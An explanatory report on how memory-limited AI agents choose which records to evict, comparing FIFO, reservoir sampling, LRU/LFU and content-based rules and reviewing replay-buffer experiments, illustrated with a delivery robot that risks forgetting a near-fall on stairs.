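# How agents with limited memory decide what to forget, and what that does to their world models and behaviour

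## What an agent's memory holds and why some of it must go

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that acts on its surroundings, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action. It may be a robot, a program that plays video games, or a language model that calls tools in a loop, which is the definition in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Most agents store part of their experience because the current observation seldom contains all the information they need. Eventually the store fills up, or keeping everything uses more resources than it is worth, and some of it must go. Eviction means removing a stored record, or detail within it, so that the agent can no longer use it. An eviction policy is the rule for choosing which record to evict. The choice matters because an agent predicts the consequences of its actions partly from what it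 has kept.

An imaginary delivery robot carries parcels round an office building and has 300 memory slots. In its second week, it rolled through a propped-open fire door onto a landing, and a front wheel went over the top stair before the robot braked and reversed. That moment fills one slot. The other 299 hold records of corridors, lifts and doorways, where the robot spends its days. Each delivery takes about 60 steps and the robot stores one record per step, so five deliveries fill the memory and the robot has to overwrite existing records during the sixth.

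### Transitions, policies and world models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, the unit of experience is the transition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, writes it as a tuple (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state. For the near-fall, these are "on the landing, facing the stairs", "forward", a large penalty, and "tilting, one wheel over the edge". An episode is a run of transitions that ends in a terminal state, such as a delivered parcel or a wrecked robot.

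A policy turns what the agent knows into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of all observations and actions so far. Keeping and using the full history takes a lot of time and space, so in practice the policy depends on the part of h that the agent has kept, or on a summary of it.

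The return from step t is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 fifteen steps away counts as 0.86 now. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its policy, and a value estimate is the agent's current approximation of that number. The landing should get a low estimate, but a robot with no record of the edge has no reason to rate it below any other stretch of floor, and may rate it higher if it lies on a short cut.

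An agent uses its world model to predict. In the narrow sense, a world model is a probability distribution over the next state, given the present state and the action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats a model in this sense as an optional part of a learning system, since "model-free" methods find a policy by trial and error without one. Zhu's much wider definition includes any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Under this definition, a language model can count as an implicit world model, because its training text is full of actions and their consequences. The wide sense is more useful for studying forgetting, because the robot can lose the stairwell whether it predicts with a trained network, a graph of the building, or a language model that reads stored examples.

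### Four kinds of memory

A replay buffer is a finite store of past transitions from which a learning agent draws training examples. It is usually a circular buffer, in which each new transition overwrites the oldest (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*). This rule is called first in, first out, or FIFO. One million transitions became the customary capacity after an influential early agent for Atari games used it. Reusing old transitions reduces the amount of new experience the agent needs and makes training more stable. The agent doesn't consult the buffer while acting, so the buffer affects behaviour only through what the agent learns from it, which may be a policy, a value estimate, a world model or all of these.

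In a state graph, nodes represent states, places or facts, and edges represent moves or relations between them. When states and actions are few, a graph can hold the entire decision problem, with probabilities and rewards on its edges. In the robot's graph, one edge would join the landing to the corridor, and another, with a heavy penalty, would join the landing to the foot of the stairs. If the planner reads the graph at every decision, losing the stairs edge affects its decisions immediately, without retraining.

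Language-model agents often have a memory store, an external collection of past episodes or facts that they search when they act. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this external memory from the internal memory in a model's weights and temporary states. It also sorts memory by function into working memory for the current task, episodic memory for particular events, semantic memory for general facts, and procedural memory for skills. If a language model planned the robot's routes, its store could hold the near-fall as an episode (what happened at the fire door, and when) or as a fact distilled from it ("never go through the third-floor fire door"). The fact is shorter, but it leaves out that somebody had propped the door open.

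The last part is the working context, which is the text the model receives when it produces its next output. It includes instructions, earlier messages, the results of tool calls and anything found by searching the store. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the context nears its limit, the agent can replace the older part with a summary or with placeholders, which is called compaction. Compaction is also eviction when the summary omits a detail and the agent has no access to another copy.

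### Why memory has a limit

Limited storage is the most obvious reason for an agent to forget, but often the weakest. A small robot may have only 300 memory slots, but a company's servers can hold years of text. Even on large servers, an unmanaged store grows linearly and retrieval slows down, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. More storage also doesn't reliably improve behaviour. When Fedus and colleagues enlarged the replay buffer tenfold, the scores of an agent called Rainbow rose by 28.7%, while those of the simpler DQN rose by 0.1%.

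For language-model agents, prompt length is the tighter constraint. One coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a software-engineering benchmark, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). Computation rises steeply with context length because a transformer (the usual design of a language model) relates every token to every other, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Models also have a hard limit on input length. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) ran four memory designs through 5,000 crafting tasks each. The three with a size limit showed no collapse. The fourth put its entire store into every prompt, and its success rate fell to zero as the store grew from about 259,000 to 291,000 tokens, past the model's input limit of 272,000. The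 rate had been only 4 to 8% before that, so the drop was small, but the 2,400 rejected prompts make its cause clear.

Performance often drops well before the context window is full, an effect known as context rot. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models that answer hard questions by searching through many documents. As the context grew, the models more often gave up or settled for wrong answers that they had called uncertain in their reasoning, even with much of the window still free. On one benchmark, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Seven methods of trimming, summarising or partitioning the context all helped, and raised GLM-4.7's average accuracy from 51.8% to between 57.5% and 60.4%. Part of the gain came from searching for longer. On the same benchmark, GLM-4.7 made 28 tool calls per question without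 such a method and 46 to 66 with one.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, got the opposite result. Nine models carried out chains of up to 32 dependent steps, such as tracking account balances or applying successive edits to a string. Shortening the context made success fall faster as the chains grew. Most of the models were small or are now old (GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku among them), so the result may not generalize to larger, newer ones. But the difference in tasks probably matters more, because a search agent can do without the dead ends that fill its context, while an agent tracking account balances needs every transaction.

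Some direct evidence suggests that the harm from a memory limit depends on what the agent discards. Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, tested an agent on tasks that involve everyday apps, such as building a music playlist from a note. The agent completed 44.0% of them with its full history. Under a tight token budget, it completed 34.5% when it dropped the oldest steps first (FIFO) and 41.1% when a small learned rule scored each past step for likely usefulness. The learned rule beat the full history on the easiest tasks (73.7% against 57.9%) but did much worse on the hardest (14.3% against 31.7%).

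Another reason for a limit is that similar records can make it harder for the agent to use the right one. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this interference and note that it arises even when the agent has lost nothing and no fact has changed. Suppose the robot's store returns three records per search. A query about the third-floor fire door may bring back three uneventful trips past it and leave out the near-fall. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, added records to a store in 50 travel-planning cases and checked whether the agent still acted on a valid update. Growing the store from 3 records to 135 lowered the success rate only from 0.51 to 0.46. The kind of record mattered far more. In a separate test with keyword search, adding eight unrelated records lowered the rate from 0.84 to 0.82, adding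 eight repetitions of old history lowered it to 0.50, and adding eight records that conflicted with the update lowered it to 0.34.

Gupta and colleagues found that the average similarity between records gave no advance warning of a drop in accuracy across 805 saved stores. Crowding could still reduce accuracy if it acts locally, among the few records that compete for one query, because this would barely change a store-wide average. Their secondary analysis gives this explanation some support. Records drew closer to their nearest neighbours about 50 writes before the first checkpoint after peak accuracy, but simply counting the records gave an equally early signal.

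Records also go stale when they stop being true, like a note about scaffolding that came down last week. In tests on 400 scenarios, *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often accept an outdated assumption in a user's question and have trouble recognising that one change should invalidate related memories. Agents that can delete records may not do so. *MINTEval* (2026) reports that one trained memory system, Mem-α, seldom deletes anything, so outdated and conflicting records accumulate.

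Staleness alone is a weak reason to evict a record, because an outdated record can still answer questions about the past or become true again. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) built a system that keeps every observation in an archive but excludes superseded facts when answering questions about the present. It scored 93.6% on questions about updated knowledge, against 60.3% when the old versions stayed active. A person's former employer, which misleads a question about her current job, remained available for a question about her previous one. Similarly, a gate across the stairwell would make the near-fall record stale, but the record would become true again if someone removed the gate for repair. If the agent has room to keep stale records, it is therefore enough to control when it uses them. When room runs out, they are natural candidates for eviction, though evicting them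 carries some risk.

### Eviction and what people confuse it with

"Forgetting" can mean several things. Eviction removes a record from memory. When sampling or retrieval fails, the record is still in memory but the agent does not use it. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, simulated a buffer of 20 transitions from which a learner drew four at a time, at random. Over repeated runs, some transitions were drawn more than ten times, and others left the buffer without ever being drawn. Never drawing a transition has the same effect on training as never storing it, but the remedy is a better sampling method rather than a larger buffer or a different eviction policy.

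Search and eviction also differ in timing. A search runs when the agent already has a question, but an eviction rule, as Lia and Mazumder stress, has to work before the question exists, so it cannot simply keep whatever is relevant to the query. Eviction mistakes also last longer, because a better search can later find a record that an earlier one missed, but no search can find an evicted record. *CrystalMem* (2026) describes a version of this, in which agents lost abilities when their memory budget shrank and did not automatically regain them when it recovered.

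Catastrophic forgetting happens in a neural network's weights, when training on new data overwrites what the network learned from old data that no longer appears. Ding and colleagues rightly distinguish this from interference between stored records, since an agent can suffer either without the other. The replay buffer links the two, because replaying old transitions is a standard protection against catastrophic forgetting but protects only what the buffer still holds. After the near-fall leaves the buffer, the robot's network may go on avoiding the stairs for a while, until enough training on flat corridors overwrites what it learned.

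In deletion on request, the operator erases data about a person because that person asked, however useful the data is. The deletion should cover every copy, including summaries and perhaps the weights of models trained on the data. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* lists privacy among the benefits of memory that forgets by design, but a rule that discards low-priority records doesn't guarantee that a particular person's data will be deleted. This report focuses on eviction and discusses the other three where they interact with it.

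### From rule to behaviour and back

An eviction rule determines what an agent keeps in memory. The agent trains its world model on these memories, or reads them when it makes a decision, so they shape its predictions. Those predictions guide its actions, its actions produce new experience, and the new experience competes with the old for space. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) presents the last part of this loop as a strength, because an agent's own experience improves its model in just the parts of the environment where its decisions matter.

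A bad eviction rule can make the same loop harm the agent. Under FIFO, the record of the robot's near-fall is lost after five deliveries. A world model retrained from scratch on the remaining 300 transitions, all on level floor, will probably predict more floor beyond the fire door. If the landing is on the way to the post room, the planner will then send the robot across it. None of these steps is certain, because the old network weights may still encode the hazard, a graph may have kept the edge, or the door may be shut. An experiment that only counts which records survived therefore doesn't test whether the world model or the robot's behaviour changed. One that measures only reward may miss the forgotten hazard until the robot has an errand near the stairs. Successful avoidance creates another problem, because a robot that stays away from the stairwell makes no new records of it.

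## The main eviction rules and what each leaves in memory

An eviction rule makes some kinds of record more common in memory than they were in the stream of records the agent produced, and others rarer. The number that best describes this effect is the survival probability, the chance that a particular record is still in memory at a particular time. A short formula gives this probability for rules that use only a record's age. For rules that use a record's content or how often the agent has used it, the probability depends on the stream. In the formulas below, N is the number of records the memory can hold, t is the number the agent has produced so far, and n is the number produced since the record in question.

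An ideal eviction rule would keep the records that will be most valuable later. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* that this differs from choosing which stored records to train on now, because it concerns long-term value. Nobody can calculate that value in advance, so each rule relies on a proxy. According to Lia and Mazumder, deployed language-model systems tend to default to recency or decay.

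### Rules based on age or chance

FIFO always overwrites the oldest record, so a record's survival probability is 1 until the Nth later write and 0 from then on. The memory is an exact copy of the last N steps and contains nothing older. FIFO storage with uniform sampling is still a common default in reinforcement learning, as Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*

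One argument for a small FIFO buffer is that recent experience is more relevant to the agent's current policy, but an agent can also favour recent records without evicting old ones. Korniak and colleagues compared a buffer of about 300,000 transitions, sampled uniformly, with a buffer of one million, sampled more often from recent transitions. They matched the average age of the training examples, but only the larger buffer could still supply a transition from 800,000 steps ago.

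Random replacement writes each new record over a slot chosen at random. Any given record escapes one write with probability 1 − 1/N, so it survives n writes with probability

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N).

In the delivery robot's 300-slot memory, the near-fall would have a 37% chance of remaining after five deliveries (300 writes), 14% after ten, and 0.7% after 25. The average lifetime is N writes, as under FIFO, but individual lifetimes vary a lot. Over a long stream, about 37% of the memory is older than N writes, which leaves about 37% of the last N steps missing.

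*On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution* (Aggarwal, 2006) calls this kind of decay memoryless, because an old record is as likely to be overwritten at the next write as a new one. The paper also shows how to slow the decay without adding slots. If the agent stores each new record only with probability q, old records are overwritten less often and the survival probability becomes q·e^(−qn/N). With q = 0.1, the memory reaches ten times further back, but nine in ten records are never stored.

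Reservoir sampling gives every record the agent has received so far the same chance of being in memory. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) describes the basic version, Algorithm R, and credits it to Alan Waterman. The first N records fill the memory. After that, record number t + 1 enters with probability N/(t + 1), in which case it replaces a stored record chosen at random.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose that after t records each one is in memory with probability N/t. This is true at t = N, when the memory holds everything. Record t + 1 then enters with probability N/(t + 1), which is the right value for it. A record already in memory is lost only if the new one enters and lands on its slot, and the probability of that is N/(t + 1) × 1/N = 1/(t + 1). An older record is therefore in memory after this step with probability

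N/t × (1 − 1/(t + 1)) = N/t × t/(t + 1) = N/(t + 1).

So the property holds at t + 1 too, and by induction at every later step. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) gets the same result by giving each record a random number on arrival and keeping the N records with the highest numbers. Since the number doesn't depend on when the record arrived, neither does the record's chance of being kept.

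Because every record has an equal chance of being kept, a reservoir gradually stops taking in new data, as Kobayashi (2025) describes in *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling towards Better Balance*. By step 10 million, a reservoir of 100,000 slots accepts only 1% of new records. By Vitter's formula for the expected number of acceptances, N(1 + ln(t/N)), about 560,000 of those 10 million records would have entered the memory, and the other 94% would never have been available for training. If the robot had already made 200 deliveries (12,000 steps) when it reached the stairs, the near-fall would have had a 2.5% chance of entering its memory, whereas FIFO would certainly have held it through the next few deliveries. A new task also takes up a smaller share of the reservoir the longer the agent has been running, which slows learning when the agent trains on replay alone,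 as Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018).

### Rules based on use

LRU and LFU come from computer caches. LRU lists records from most to least recently used and evicts the one at the bottom. If the agent never uses any of its records, LRU is the same as FIFO. Each use moves a record back to the top, so a record that the agent keeps using can last indefinitely. A record that the agent never uses survives at most N writes, and fewer if the agent uses older records in the meantime, because those move above it.

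*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), a paper on memory for language-model agents, gives a condition under which LRU's ordering is the best one. If the value of a record is v·e^(−λ·age), so that it decays at a fixed rate λ, the oldest records contribute least and should go first. But this ordering is only guaranteed to be right when the starting values v are roughly equal. Suppose the near-fall starts out worth 1,000 times as much as a stretch of corridor, and both lose value at the rate λ = 1/N. The near-fall is then worth more than a brand-new corridor record until it is 6.9N writes old (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9), but LRU would have evicted it after N writes at the latest, unless the agent had used it in the meantime.

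LFU counts how often the agent uses each record and evicts the one with the lowest count. New records start from zero, so once the agent has used every older record at least once, LFU evicts the newest record at the next write unless the agent uses it first. A record with 500 uses stays long after the agent has stopped needing it. Many implementations reduce this effect by letting counts decay.

Under both rules, a record's survival depends on what the agent looks up, so neither has a survival formula in terms of N and t alone. Both also suit a memory store better than a replay buffer with uniform sampling. A lookup in a memory store is some evidence that the record is relevant, but the agent draws records from the buffer at random, so a high count there means only that the record was drawn often by chance or has been there a long time.

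### Rules based on content

The rules in this group give each record a score and evict the lowest. One such score is surprise, measured by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what the agent expected from an action and what it got:

|δ| = |r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|.

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the robot expected a return of 5 from rolling forward onto the stairs, received a penalty of 100, and expected a return of 0 from then on. The error is 105, which puts the record at the top of the ranking. After training, Q(s, a) might be −98, so the error would fall to 2 and the record would become one of the first to be evicted.

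Surprise is a risky basis for eviction, even though it works well in prioritised replay, the sampling method described by Fujita, in which the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority. In prioritised replay, a low-priority record stays in the buffer and its priority can rise again. Once evicted, it is unavailable if the network's predictions later get worse in the region it came from, as de Bruin and colleagues warn they can. Isele and Cosgun object that large errors show what the agent has not yet learned, which is a poor guide to what it needs to preserve what it has learned.

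Surprise-based retention also favours noisy records, because a faulty sensor reading produces a large error. When de Bruin and colleagues added noise to the sensors and motor of a simulated pendulum, position noise in the training batches was about 8% larger with surprise-based retention than with a rule that kept the records in which the agent had explored most. The second rule scores exploration by how far an action departed from what the policy would have chosen. This score is fixed when the agent writes the record, so later learning can't lower it.

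A reward-based rule ranks records by the size of the return that followed, |Gₜ|. It ignores the sign, so it keeps large penalties as well as large rewards. The steps just before a penalty also score highly, because discounting shrinks the penalty only a little over a few steps. But other large returns can rank as high as the near-fall. If a delivered parcel earns 100 points, thousands of routine deliveries have the same score as the near-fall. De Bruin and colleagues mention an earlier method that keeps only the transitions with the highest immediate rewards, which would delete the near-fall first.

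For coverage-based retention, Isele and Cosgun count how many other records in memory lie within a fixed distance d of each record, and evict the one with the most neighbours. The rule does not use outcomes as such. It thins out crowded regions and keeps isolated records, which favours outliers and rare events. In the idealised case where experience falls into R separate clusters, a memory of N records tends towards holding N/R from each, and a cluster with fewer than that keeps all its records.

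What this rule keeps depends on the distance measure. If it barely separates "on the landing, facing the stairs" from "in the corridor, facing a door", the near-fall counts as one more corridor record and the rule thins it out with the rest. Counting neighbours also takes a lot of computation. De Bruin and colleagues consider an exact density calculation practical only for small problems, though Isele and Cosgun suggest comparing each record with a random sample of the memory to reduce the computation.

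Weighted retention scores combine several of these proxies. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describes each record m at time t by a list of numbers φ(m, t) and computes

s = w·φ(m, t) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The score weights features that include age, time since last use, the logarithm of the number of uses, redundancy, specificity and whether the episode succeeded. It reproduces FIFO when all the weight is on age, and LRU when all the weight is on time since last use.

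Reddy's fixed weights penalise old, unused and redundant records, and records of failed attempts. Penalising failure is reasonable for the household tasks he used, because an agent that retrieves a failed attempt may copy it. But the same penalty would count against the near-fall, which is valuable because it records a failure the robot should not repeat. The near-fall would also be old and probably unused. Only its low redundancy and its specificity would count in its favour, and the weights would determine whether they are enough to keep it.

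### Fifty hazards in ten million steps

Suppose an agent can store 100,000 records, lives through 10 million steps, and meets a hazard in 50 of them, a frequency of one in 200,000. FIFO holds the last 1% of the steps, and a reservoir holds a random 1%. If the hazards occur at random times, each memory contains 0.5 hazard records on average and has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% chance of containing at least one. Random replacement gives the same average and almost exactly the same chance. If the hazards were exactly 200,000 steps apart, FIFO would contain a hazard record half the time, because its window is half as long as the gap.

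The rules give different results when hazards occur close together in time. For instance, an agent may meet most of its hazards early, before it learns to avoid them. The table shows the average number of hazard records in memory at the end.

| Rule | Hazards at random times | All in the first million steps | All in the last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Random replacement | 0.5 | almost 0 | 32 |
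| Reservoir sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coverage, hazards far from other states | up to 50 | up to 50 | up to 50 |

For random replacement, "almost 0" means a chance below 10⁻³⁷ that even one early hazard remains. Because decay is exponential, repeated hazards stay in memory longer, but the time grows only logarithmically with their number. If 50 hazards arrive in a single burst, the expected number left falls below one after N × ln 50, or about 390,000, writes.

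The coverage figures depend on how varied the rest of the agent's experience is. If it forms 1,000 clusters, each has room for about 100 records, so all 50 hazards fit. With 10,000 clusters, each has room for about ten records, so the rule keeps about ten hazards. If the distance measure groups the hazards with 9,950 ordinary records, and 100 records from that cluster survive, the expected number of surviving hazards is again 0.5. The table has no rows for LRU, LFU, surprise and reward because their results would depend on further assumptions about lookups, learning and rewards.

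Now suppose the agent estimates how often hazards occur by counting those in its memory and dividing by 100,000. With a reservoir, the estimate is right on average over many agents, but no single agent gets it right. About 61% of them find no hazard and estimate zero. The rest find at least one, so they estimate at least one in 100,000, which is twice the true frequency. If coverage keeps all 50 hazards, the agent estimates one in 2,000, which is a hundred times too high. FIFO gives the same estimate when all the hazards are recent, but in that case the estimate is correct for the last 100,000 steps, and the reservoir badly understates the present danger.

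For a world model, the probability of each outcome given the state and action usually matters more than how often that state and action appear in memory. The model can correctly predict what follows from action a in state s even if s is over-represented. De Bruin and colleagues argue that changing the mix of examples through sampling needs no correction as long as the examples still represent the transitions and rewards accurately. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same risky place 1,000 times and come to harm 50 times, a rate of 5%. If a rule based only on the state and action keeps 100 of these records, about five will be harmful, so the rate stays near 5%. A rule that depends on the outcome, such as one based on surprise, might keep all 50 harmful records and 50 harmless ones, and a world model trained on those would predict harm half the time.

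### Correcting by inverse survival probability

When the agent knows each record's probability of surviving, it can correct this kind of distortion on average with a method from survey statistics. It gives a record that had a probability p of surviving a weight of 1/p, because that record stands for 1/p records of its kind. To estimate the total of some quantity h over the whole stream, such as the number of hazards, it adds up h/p over the records still in memory. Aggarwal shows that the expected value of this sum is the true total, provided every record had some chance of surviving.

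For example, if the coverage rule kept all 50 hazards, each has p = 1 and a weight of 1. The other 99,950 records come from 9,999,950 ordinary steps, so on average each had p ≈ 0.01 and needs a weight of about 100. The weighted frequency is then 50 in 10 million, which is correct. However, coverage doesn't supply p, so the agent would have to keep a running count of how many records each region had produced. Random replacement is easier, because p follows from a record's age. In a reservoir every record has the same weight, t/N, so the correction scales up totals but doesn't change frequencies.

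Large weights make the estimate erratic. In Aggarwal's formula, each record in the stream adds h²(1/p − 1) to the variance. For 50 hazards with p = 0.01, the variance is 50 × 99 = 4,950 and the standard deviation is about 70, which is more than the true count. An agent with a reservoir would estimate zero hazards 61% of the time, 100 hazards 31% of the time, and 200 or more otherwise. If the same memory used random replacement, a record one million writes old would have a weight of about 22,000, and a single surviving record of that age could dominate the estimate.

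Weighting can't recover missing records, so an agent that has lost every hazard record estimates zero hazards whatever weights it uses. The estimate is right on average only because agents that happen to keep a hazard record overestimate, which offsets the underestimates of those that lost it. Under FIFO, early hazard records are certain to be lost, since p is exactly zero for anything older than N writes. Weighting can't restore lost detail either. If the 50 hazards happened at 50 different staircases and one record survives with a weight of 100, the agent estimates 100 accidents at that staircase and has no information about the other 49.

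Correction may also work against the eviction rule's purpose. A designer might choose a coverage rule so that the network trains often on rare states, and full correction would shrink those states' influence back to 50 parts in 10 million. De Bruin and colleagues therefore advise checking whether the change in distribution was intended before correcting for it.

The requirement that p be above zero, which statisticians call positivity, causes a further problem for rules that learn a record's value from its use. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) studied systems that score each memory by how much it improves the agent's answers. A memory can affect an answer only if the search retrieves it, so one that is never retrieved scores near zero, just like a useless one. An eviction rule that relies on the score can't tell them apart. This affected 54% of the memories needed to answer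 questions in one benchmark of long conversations, and 67% in another.

Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the agent's context for memories chosen at random with known probabilities. With two such places, 90 queries and 32 candidate memories, each memory gets five or six trials. Inverse-probability weighting then gives each memory a score. The chance that a needed memory outranked an unneeded one rose from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. That is still a weak basis for an irreversible decision. The trials also have to happen before eviction.

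### What each rule assumes about the future

Isele and Cosgun start from the principle that an agent performs best when the distribution it trains on matches the one it will meet, so FIFO is right if the near future will resemble the last N steps. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot in a building that has just been remodelled, since its older records describe walls that have moved. Reservoir sampling is right if the future will resemble the agent's whole life so far. In the remodelled building, it would still keep records of the old walls in proportion to the time the robot spent among them. Random replacement lies between the two, because the chance that a record survives falls gradually with its age. LRU similarly suits an agent that will look up what it looked up lately, and LFU suits one that will look up what it has looked up most often.

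An agent that uses coverage treats every state it has visited as one that might matter again, without predicting how often each will recur. This helps when a brief experience is more important than its frequency suggests. In one of Isele and Cosgun's tests, a simulated car trained for 2,000 steps on turning right and then for 25,000 on crossing a six-lane road. A lifetime reservoir would give right turns about 7% of its slots, and coverage kept more of them than the reservoir did. However, coverage also fills slots with places the agent will never see again.

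Keeping the most surprising memories assumes that the agent will need whatever it currently predicts badly, and keeping the most rewarding ones assumes that large returns mark the moments worth remembering. A weighted score's assumptions are in its weights. Reddy set one set of weights by hand and tuned another on 20 household tasks. If a hazard never comes up in the tuning tasks, the tuning does not favour weights that would preserve memories of it.

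A designer who doesn't trust any single forecast can divide the memory between eviction rules. Isele and Cosgun pair a long-term store with a small FIFO buffer so that the network trains on every new transition at least for a while. Kobayashi passes records that leave a FIFO buffer on to a reservoir. Dividing the memory leaves fewer slots for each rule. If the agent with 50 early hazards gave half of its 100,000 slots to FIFO and half to a reservoir, its chance of still having a hazard record at the end would fall from 39% to 22%.

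## What tests of replay buffers have found

Researchers compare eviction rules by training agents that differ only in the rule they use and measuring their performance. FIFO can make an agent lose old skills when it learns several tasks one after another, but it is hard to beat when the agent keeps practising the same tasks.

### Five intersections in sequence

Isele and Cosgun trained a network to get a simulated car through road intersections. A separate controller chose the path, so the network only decided when to go and how long to wait. The five tasks were a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, driving straight across, and crossing a six-lane road. They trained the network on 10,000 transitions from each task before moving to the next, and regularly tested it on all five. They chose an order of tasks that produced forgetting, so the experiment shows that forgetting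 can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

With an unlimited buffer, the network kept its earlier skills and outperformed networks that had trained on a single task for the same number of steps. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 transitions, it forgot them. A buffer of that size loses its last record of the old task 1,000 steps into the new one, and the network then trains for another 9,000 steps without any. Training on the six-lane road lowered the success rate on all three single-lane tasks, and training on right turns lowered it on the other tasks. Training on driving straight across, however, initially improved performance on every task.

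Isele and Cosgun added a long-term memory beside a small FIFO buffer and tried four rules for choosing what to store in it. The network still forgot earlier tasks when the rule was surprise or reward. Reservoir sampling (which they call distribution matching) and coverage prevented this, and the network performed nearly as well as with an unlimited buffer. Reservoir sampling did slightly better than coverage, but Isele and Cosgun expect that the better of the two could vary by domain.

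They attribute the failure of surprise to the problem raised earlier, that large errors mark what the network has not yet learned. Once the car has mastered right turns, its ordinary right-turn records produce small errors, so it discards them first. The remaining records are mostly ones the network still gets wrong, and they do little to preserve the skill. In exploratory tests, keeping the records with the smallest errors didn't work well either. This suggests that the problem is partly that ranking by error leaves an unrepresentative sample, whichever end the agent keeps.

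The reward rule filled the memory with transitions that had large returns, so the network had little data for learning which earlier actions had led to those returns.

These tests gave every task equal time, which suits a reservoir. In the unequal test mentioned earlier, the agent trained for 2,000 steps on right turns and then 25,000 on the six-lane road. Coverage and the reservoir did about equally well on the six-lane road, but coverage preserved right turns better. The reservoir's results on right turns also varied more, which Isele and Cosgun attribute to chance in which records it kept. This is the closest of their driving tests to the problem of a rare hazard, although a task that lasts 2,000 steps isn't really rare.

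The reservoir also did best in two smaller experiments outside driving, finding goals in a grid of four rooms and recognising handwritten digits that the network saw two at a time. Surprise did fairly well on the digits, but coverage did worse than usual, probably because it is hard to define a useful distance between images.

The driving results lack information that is important for judging safety, because Isele and Cosgun counted both collisions and timeouts as failures. We can't tell from the success rates whether a car that had forgotten how to turn right drove into traffic or just stayed at the junction.

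### How small a reservoir can be

Rolnick and colleagues tested much larger reservoirs on a much longer stream. One network cycled through three tasks in simulated 3D rooms for 900 million frames, with reservoirs of 450, 50 or 5 million frames. Half of its training data was new and half came from the reservoir. The table shows the average reward over the whole run.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
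|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Reservoir of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |
| Reservoir of 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| Reservoir of 450 million frames | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |

Cutting the reservoir to a ninetieth of its size lowered the average reward by at most 3.4%. But an average over the whole run smooths out temporary drops, and the learning curves showed slight forgetting with the smallest reservoir. Rolnick and colleagues suggest the network may have overfitted to the few examples it replayed so often.

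The experiment supports replay more clearly than it supports reservoir sampling, because it had no FIFO buffer of the same size for comparison. Part of the benefit also came from an extra training objective that penalised the network for departing from its old outputs on replayed frames. Without this objective, the score on keys and doors fell from 18.13 to 16.63. The experiment shows that a small random sample can preserve a common skill, but it did not test whether such a sample can preserve the memory of a rare event. If the three tasks took equal time, even the smallest reservoir held about 1.7 million frames of each.

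### When success fills the buffer

An agent can also lose a skill while practising a single task. De Bruin and colleagues trained a network to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the network first had to swing it to one side to build momentum. A FIFO buffer held the last 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes.

In one run, the network could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes, though it preferred one. As it explored less and kept succeeding in the same way, the buffer filled with similar swings. By episode 390, the network could no longer swing the pendulum up in the other direction. Both directions earned the same reward, so the preference could easily flip, and each flip rapidly changed the buffer's contents. After a few flips, by episode 507, the network could not balance the pendulum at all.

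Average performance over many runs also declined. An agent that stored all 400,000 transitions, and replayed the surprising ones more often, reliably found a nearly optimal policy. The two agents differed in both eviction rule and sampling method, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. In a second experiment, De Bruin and colleagues isolated the effect of data variety by keeping the FIFO buffer but replacing some of the incoming transitions with artificial ones, which started from random states or used random actions. Learning became much more stable, especially with small buffers.

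In an earlier paper, *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, the same group (De Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion on a robot control problem. They stress the value of "negative experiences" that are far from good behaviour, and report that learning can fail when the stored samples are too similar. Weeks of faultless deliveries could therefore make the delivery robot's buffer worse by filling it with similar samples.

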